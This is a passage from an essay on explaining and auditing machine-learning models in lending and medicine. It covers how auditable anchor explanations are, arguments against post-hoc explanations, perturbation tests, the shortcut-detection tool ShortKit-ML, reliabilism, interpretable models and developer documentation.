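Here $\varepsilon$ is the precision the auditors want, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed numbers. With so little data, the auditors' estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the number of people needed grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. A second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with an amount of data that also grows as $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions does determine how much data the auditors need.

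The anchor "large debts" covers half of all applicants in the small loan model, so a few dozen customers could test it. But if each explanation covers only one person in a million, and 10,000 customers pool their letters, about 99% of the explanations will cover none of the other customers.

Regions this small are plausible when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Around a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight boundary within a ball either has an error of at least one in six or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20, the number in the German Credit data. Data about real applicants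 do not lie on spheres, and the researchers say that anchors can be both useful and checkable for tables with few features. They expect the regions to be extremely small for images.

If the lender had invented its explanations, customers could find good evidence of this with less data. Among the 10,000 customers, there would be about 100 instances of one person falling within another's region, and many of these would show a mismatch. The customers still could not tell whether all the explanations were mediocre or a few were worthless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose their measure because an average does not distinguish between these situations.

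SHAP does not fit the researchers' framework, because SHAP values come without a region or a rule that applies to other people. A customer who learns that income contributed −0.15 cannot use anyone else's decision to check that explanation in this way. The researchers regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because explanations that pass may still mislead people in other ways.

They conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can do this. The Austrian expert's proposal would have given CK some of that access. A formula applies to everyone, so she could have tested it on every score in the list if the list also included the data behind each score. But that would have meant showing her other people's data, and after the Court's ruling, an authority or a court would have to approve that first.

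### Holding institutions to their reasons

An explanation can be useful even when the lender has chosen it to suit itself, because it commits the lender to a reason. A bank that says it refused a loan because of large debts will find that decision harder to defend if the applicant proves that the debts belong to someone else, or if another customer with the same debts and a lower income got the loan. Knowing this, the bank may check its reasons before sending them and avoid factors it would be embarrassed to name.

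CK's case gives some support to this view. One of her best arguments was that the refusal contradicted the agency's own account, which gave her a very good credit standing. She could point this out without knowing how the model worked. But she discovered the contradiction only because the account was so badly wrong, and she had to go through several courts to make use of it.

Bordt and colleagues give a reason to expect less pressure to be truthful in ordinary cases. People who repeatedly explain themselves to the same listener have an incentive to tell the truth, because the listener will eventually notice if they don't, but a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once. A regulator or consumer group would strengthen the incentive by collecting the bank's explanations over several years, though it would face the difficulties with small regions.

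A commitment also has to be specific enough for someone to break it. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the applicant can return with that income and ask for the loan. A notice that gives only "length of residence" as the reason commits the lender to very little.

The lender must also be unable to replace a reason that someone has disproved. American administrative law restricts government agencies in this way, as Babic and Cohen (2023) mention in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that courts may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule does not bind private lenders. It also assumes that the agency had its reasons at the time, whereas a lender can generate an explanation after the model has made the decision and try another method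 if the first explanation fails.

### The case against requiring explanations

Babic and Cohen cite *Chenery* while arguing against the growing consensus that the law should require explainable AI. One of their examples is a 2022 Canadian bill that would have required organisations to give people "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction. They argue that the usual methods cannot provide these, because the explanations they produce come after the fact and are neither unique nor sincere.

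Babic and Cohen draw three consequences. First, the explanations often give people poor guidance on what to do next. Second, they often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision, because a separate algorithm, which Babic and Cohen call "insincere-by-design", constructs them afterwards. Third, the explanations cannot support blame or resentment. To blame a loan officer for a refusal, one usually needs to know why the officer refused, and a plausible account written later by somebody else would not establish the officer's reason.

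The second argument works better against some explanations than others. LIME approximates the complex model with a simple one, which may give weight to features the complex model does not use. But if a lender tells an applicant that the score would have been 0.80 without the large debts, and running the model confirms it, the statement is true no matter when the lender worked it out. Such a statement may not give the whole reason for the refusal, but it can guide the applicant, and it can support a legal complaint if the changed feature is race. People can also blame the lender, who chose the model and the explanation, without attributing motives to an algorithm.

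The first argument is harder to answer because it applies even when every explanation is true. An applicant who is given one of a hundred true explanations may spend a year acting on it when acting on another would have taken a month.

Babic and Cohen recommend considering interpretable models, such as linear formulas and shallow decision trees, which people can read directly. They acknowledge that these models are sometimes less accurate, including in medicine, but argue that lawmakers should face this tradeoff openly instead of accepting the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanations.

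A readable model would not end disputes over which reasons to report. The small loan model is a formula with only two features, yet a lender could still blame the same refusal on income, debt or both. The Court has also ruled out sending people a complex formula in place of an explanation, so for all but the simplest models someone would still have to decide what to put in the letter. However, a customer's lawyer who had the formula could work out what the lender had left out.

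## Other evidence that a model's decisions are sound

An examiner who can run a lender's model can check the lender's account of it by changing a suspected factor, leaving everything else alone and recording what happens to the score. Tests on new groups of people, a long record of correct predictions and the developers' own files can also count for or against a model, even without a trustworthy explanation of its decisions.

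### Changing one factor many times

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing, also proved that a much simpler method works. To find out whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Name the feature and choose the range over which to vary it.
2. Pick $n$ values at random from that range and run the model on each, keeping the other features fixed.
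3. Conclude that the model responds to the feature if the output ever changes, and that it ignores the feature otherwise.

A model that ignores the feature always passes, because its output cannot change. A model that responds only in a narrow part of the range might also pass, by luck. To control that risk, the auditor needs a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must then differ at least slightly for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. With a range of length $\delta$, the chance that at least one of the $n$ values reveals the effect is

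$$\mathrm{Sens}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the range has a length of 1, the score can change by at most 2 per unit, and the auditor wants to catch any effect of 0.1 or more. Each query has a 10% chance of revealing such an effect, so 44 queries have a 99% chance. If the effect peaks at the edge of the range, the stretch where a query would reveal it is half as long, and the auditor needs about 90 queries. SHAP values can still mislead people about models that meet the same limit on steepness.

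The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features might matter in combination. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output. By the same calculation, 20 pixels would take more than 200 million. These figures assume the model is as hard to test as possible. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can paste the whole tag onto pictures and treat it as one feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A few hundred pictures will usually be enough to show whether the tag affects the model's output.

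But the procedure can only test a feature that the auditor already suspects and can alter, such as the tag. It would miss a slight difference in grain that nobody has noticed. Kroll (2018) writes in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that, for technical reasons, no audit of inputs and outputs can guarantee a complete account of what a program does. And even if the audit shows that the score changes with the applicant's age, someone still has to decide whether it should.

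### New sites and subgroups

Testing a model on data from a different source can expose a bad factor that nobody has thought of. If a network relies on the position of one hospital's labels, its accuracy will probably fall at a hospital that puts them elsewhere, and testers can notice the fall without knowing its cause. The classifier that used the word "Posting" to recognise atheists did far worse on web pages than on newsgroup posts held back from training.

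Differences in a model's performance within a single hospital can be just as revealing. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so it marks patients they have already diagnosed. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have a drain, and the network finds 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall rate of 86% looks respectable, but the 50% rate is the relevant one for patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

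Somebody had to think of separating the patients by drain. Cajas and colleagues describe methods that don't require anyone to choose the groups in advance. These methods group inputs that a network represents similarly and look for groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the inputs in those groups have in common.

Such errors don't appear if the same accidental pattern is in the data everywhere. The model that relied on patients' posture in Oh and Jin's example would pass at every hospital, and the asthma rule would probably pass wherever asthma patients went straight to intensive care. Accuracy can also fall when a model relies on a sound sign of disease, because the sign may be harder to see on older equipment.

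ShortKit-ML is a software package that searches for shortcuts more systematically. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs, and combines 20 detection methods. Each method looks for signs that the embeddings $E$ contain information about an attribute $A$, such as sex, beyond what the diagnosis $Y$ already accounts for:

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

Cajas and colleagues ran 13 of the methods on about 2,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, using several networks for each collection. They also ran most of the methods on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, and three methods reported one every time. The table shows how many of the other ten flagged each attribute in the real X-rays.

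| | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 3–5 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2–3 | 2 | 2 |

Linear classifiers could predict sex from the embeddings but not race. Cajas and colleagues infer that the networks encode race in a more scattered form, which an audit using only linear classifiers would miss. The evidence for this is thin. For every network, the methods gave exactly the same pattern of results for age as for race. One method that often flagged the X-rays also flagged every shortcut-free dataset once the embeddings reached 512 numbers, and some of the X-ray embeddings were longer than that. Banerjee and colleagues had also predicted race from a disease network by training only a new final layer.

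Agreement between methods is more dependable than a warning from any single method. When the researchers required seven of twelve methods to agree, the false alarms on artificial data disappeared. But only five methods detected the weakest planted shortcuts, so this rule would have missed them.

The package also needs a label for each attribute, such as every patient's recorded sex, so it can test only for attributes that have already been labelled. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that an attribute's presence in the embeddings does not prove that the model uses it or that anyone is harmed.

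### A good record

A consistent record of being right may be enough to justify relying on a model. Reliabilists judge a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it, and do not require anyone to understand that process. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because experience showed that it relieved pain, though no one yet knew how.

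Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops this view for algorithms but requires more than a list of past successes. A reliable algorithm must be disposed to give true answers in most cases, including new ones. Durán looks for three kinds of evidence of this: technical performance, a connection to established scientific knowledge and expertise, and scrutiny by others, for instance through replication.

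The second kind matters for a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 pictures, and Durán gives the accuracy as about 95%. When they retrained the network with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs and had not just memorised them. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing its classifications. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any body of knowledge about them.

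This verdict on the network is surely right, but it makes reliabilism less of an alternative to understanding, because Durán relies on what people know about crime to reject the face classifier. If a model relies on a texture that nobody can name, people can't judge whether it fits established knowledge, and the only evidence left is the model's performance and scrutiny by others. *Beyond Accuracy*, another paper on justification in machine learning, proposes measuring how far a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features, but someone first has to identify which features are irrelevant.

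A model's track record also covers only the conditions in which the model made its predictions. After 3,000 correct predictions in a row, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, provided the next cases resemble the earlier ones. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from nature. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly, and they land in it and get stuck.

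Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Watson had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its answers came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The American results could not show whether Danish doctors should follow Watson, although the doctors' disagreement with it does not prove that it was wrong.

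Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can justify acting on that output when the decision seriously affects someone's life. A risk score may correctly predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners will be re-arrested, but a prisoner with new or extenuating facts has no way to have them factored into the score. Smart and colleagues therefore want such models used within human procedures that let people challenge a decision and hold someone responsible for it. A longer record of reliability would not remove this need, just as more evidence that typing errors predict loan default would not entitle a lender to base decisions on them.

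### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes settings and to build interpretable ones instead. If a model is a short formula or a small set of rules, people can read exactly which factors it uses and how it combines them, without choosing a baseline or relying on a separate method that might misreport those factors.

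Rudin's proposal makes the first premise of the audit argument true, but not the third. Hardly anyone could explain why the scoring table favoured loan applicants who had just moved house, even though anyone could read the table. A readable table still helps an auditor, because the odd rule is visible and someone can investigate it.

A model's size also limits how much of it people can understand. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes models that a person can grasp as a whole from those, such as long lists of rules, that can only be inspected one step at a time. A formula with 500 terms shows exactly how the model decides, but few readers would notice that two of its terms combine to penalise a particular group.

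How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the data. Rudin argues that interpretable and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in many tables of records. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid, who found that two variables, age and the number of previous convictions, predicted re-offending about as well as a tool that uses 137. In the pneumonia project, however, neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression.

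Readable models can lose much more accuracy when a prediction rests on many weak signals. A readable version of the hypothetical model that used only ten of its 1,000 measurements would do only slightly better than guessing. Images are also a problem, because a formula over individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Even Attri-Net, a classifier designed for readability, needs a deep network to draw its maps.

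Comparisons on held-back data can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. The hip-fracture network looked accurate until the researchers matched patients on hospital and patient variables. A readable model based on the bone itself, with a lower AUC before the matching, would have been far more useful to a radiologist. A hospital should therefore check that the extra accuracy holds outside the original data before giving up readability for it.

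### Records of how the model was built

Selbst and Barocas look for the missing justification in the developers' work. If nobody can say why a rule makes sense, people can still ask what the developers were trying to achieve, what constraints they faced, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses its output. An explanation of the model leaves most of this out. For example, one lender may automatically refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while another sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender might use an accurate prediction of default to find people it can overcharge, and a critic can condemn that without knowing any of the factors in the model.

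Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses a disproportionate number of Black applicants, some of whom sue. In court, an engineer cannot explain why the data predict default. If the law accepted only intuitive factors, the lender would lose. But the lender's records might show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. The lender would then have a relevant reason for using the data, even though nobody understands why they predict default. Forbidding their use would have made the outcome worse for the people the law is meant to protect.

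The records might instead show that more intuitive features worked just as well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas find this reason harder to assess but think a court should at least hear it.

Kroll also wants to know how developers chose a system's requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. In aviation and other fields where failures can kill people, developers present an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll argues that calling a system inscrutable excuses its owners too easily, because they must have had some reason to think it fit for use, and that having none would be malpractice.

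Kroll is stricter than Selbst and Barocas about strange factors. He thinks critical evaluation should lead developers to reject a credit model that relies on the quality of a borrower's clothes, because good clothes may be strongly correlated with income but do not make anyone creditworthy. Selbst and Barocas would give a lender more room to defend such a factor by showing why it was better than the alternatives.

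Good records show that the developers took care, but not that they were right. The pneumonia researchers were careful but still did not know what their neural network had learned about chest pain. Developers can document only the problems they noticed, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to write its records with the court in mind. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will be impossible to judge even with full documentation.

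Outsiders also have to be able to see the files. Kroll observes that information about design almost always exists but generally does not reach the reviewers who need it. Selbst and Barocas suggest either publishing an impact statement, as American agencies do for projects that affect the environment, or keeping the documents private until a lawsuit or an audit requires them. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess high-risk data processing privately and to consult the data protection authority if the assessment reveals a high risk to people's rights.

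An auditor can learn what to test even from routine records. A note that one department used a different scanner for emergency patients would have made the scanner an obvious factor to test in the hip-fracture data, without anyone having to recognise it in a heat map.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

People accept much less than this from one another, and Zerilli argues that machines should be held to the same standard. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear its reasons, perhaps that it wants to protect nearby parks, but they don't expect an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Neural networks are opaque in much the same way as brains, and they increasingly do jobs that people used to do. Zerilli concludes that a short account of a system's reasons should be enough to assess its decisions, unless something relevant sets that system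 apart.

The account need not describe the system's inner workings, but it must be brief and let people predict what the system will do with other inputs. The LIME explanation of the wolf classifier meets this standard. Someone who learns that the classifier takes snow as a sign of a wolf can predict its answers and see that snow is a bad reason for them.

Many explanations fail this standard. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often failed it in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on trained networks, and language models' explanations of their own answers left most prediction errors uncorrected. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper account when an explanation does not support reliable predictions, so these results narrow the argument but do not refute it.

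He also sees no reason to expect a network's explanations to be less faithful than a person's, partly because the networks he discusses are too simple to have motives to deceive. But a lender choosing among several defensible explanations does have such motives.

People do not judge human experts by their explanations alone. A radiologist has passed examinations, worked under supervision and built up a record that a hospital can review. If a colleague doubts a diagnosis, the radiologist can point to a shadow that both of them can see. When a network relies on a pattern that people cannot perceive, there is nothing comparable to show the colleague. Duede argues in *Synthese* that the grounds for trusting instruments differ from those for trusting experts, and that trust in deep learning cannot be reduced to either kind of trust.

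A model also applies its mistakes to every applicant, whereas a loan officer with a strange prejudice harms only the people that officer sees. But a model is much easier to test. It can be given the same application 44 times with one detail changed, while a loan officer would likely notice the repetition. If people accept explanations from one another partly because they have nothing better, it makes sense to ask for test results as well when the decisions come from a model.

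Zerilli's argument succeeds against the demand for a complete account of a network's calculations, which would be useless to most people. But it does not show that an explanation is enough when nobody knows how to judge the factor it identifies. Zerilli concedes that when a system relies on a correlation that existing knowledge cannot account for, even a rich explanation may leave a reviewer unable to judge the decision.

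### Explanations as leads

An explanation can still help an auditor who plans to check it. After LIME picked out "Posting" and similar words, Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed on the web pages that the classifier did better without them. DeGrave and colleagues checked the dermatologists' finding about pinkness by changing the tint of real photographs. Neither conclusion depended on trusting the explanation.

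Used this way, an explanation can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. In the hypothetical group of 100 models, heat maps highlighted a hospital tag for nine of the ten flawed models but also for 45 sound ones. An auditor who pasted the tag onto a few hundred pictures and tested all 54 of those models on them would identify the nine flawed ones and rule out the other 45.

The auditor would miss the tenth model, because its map showed nothing suspicious. But after noticing the tag on one map, the auditor can run the same test on all 100 models, including those whose maps look clean.
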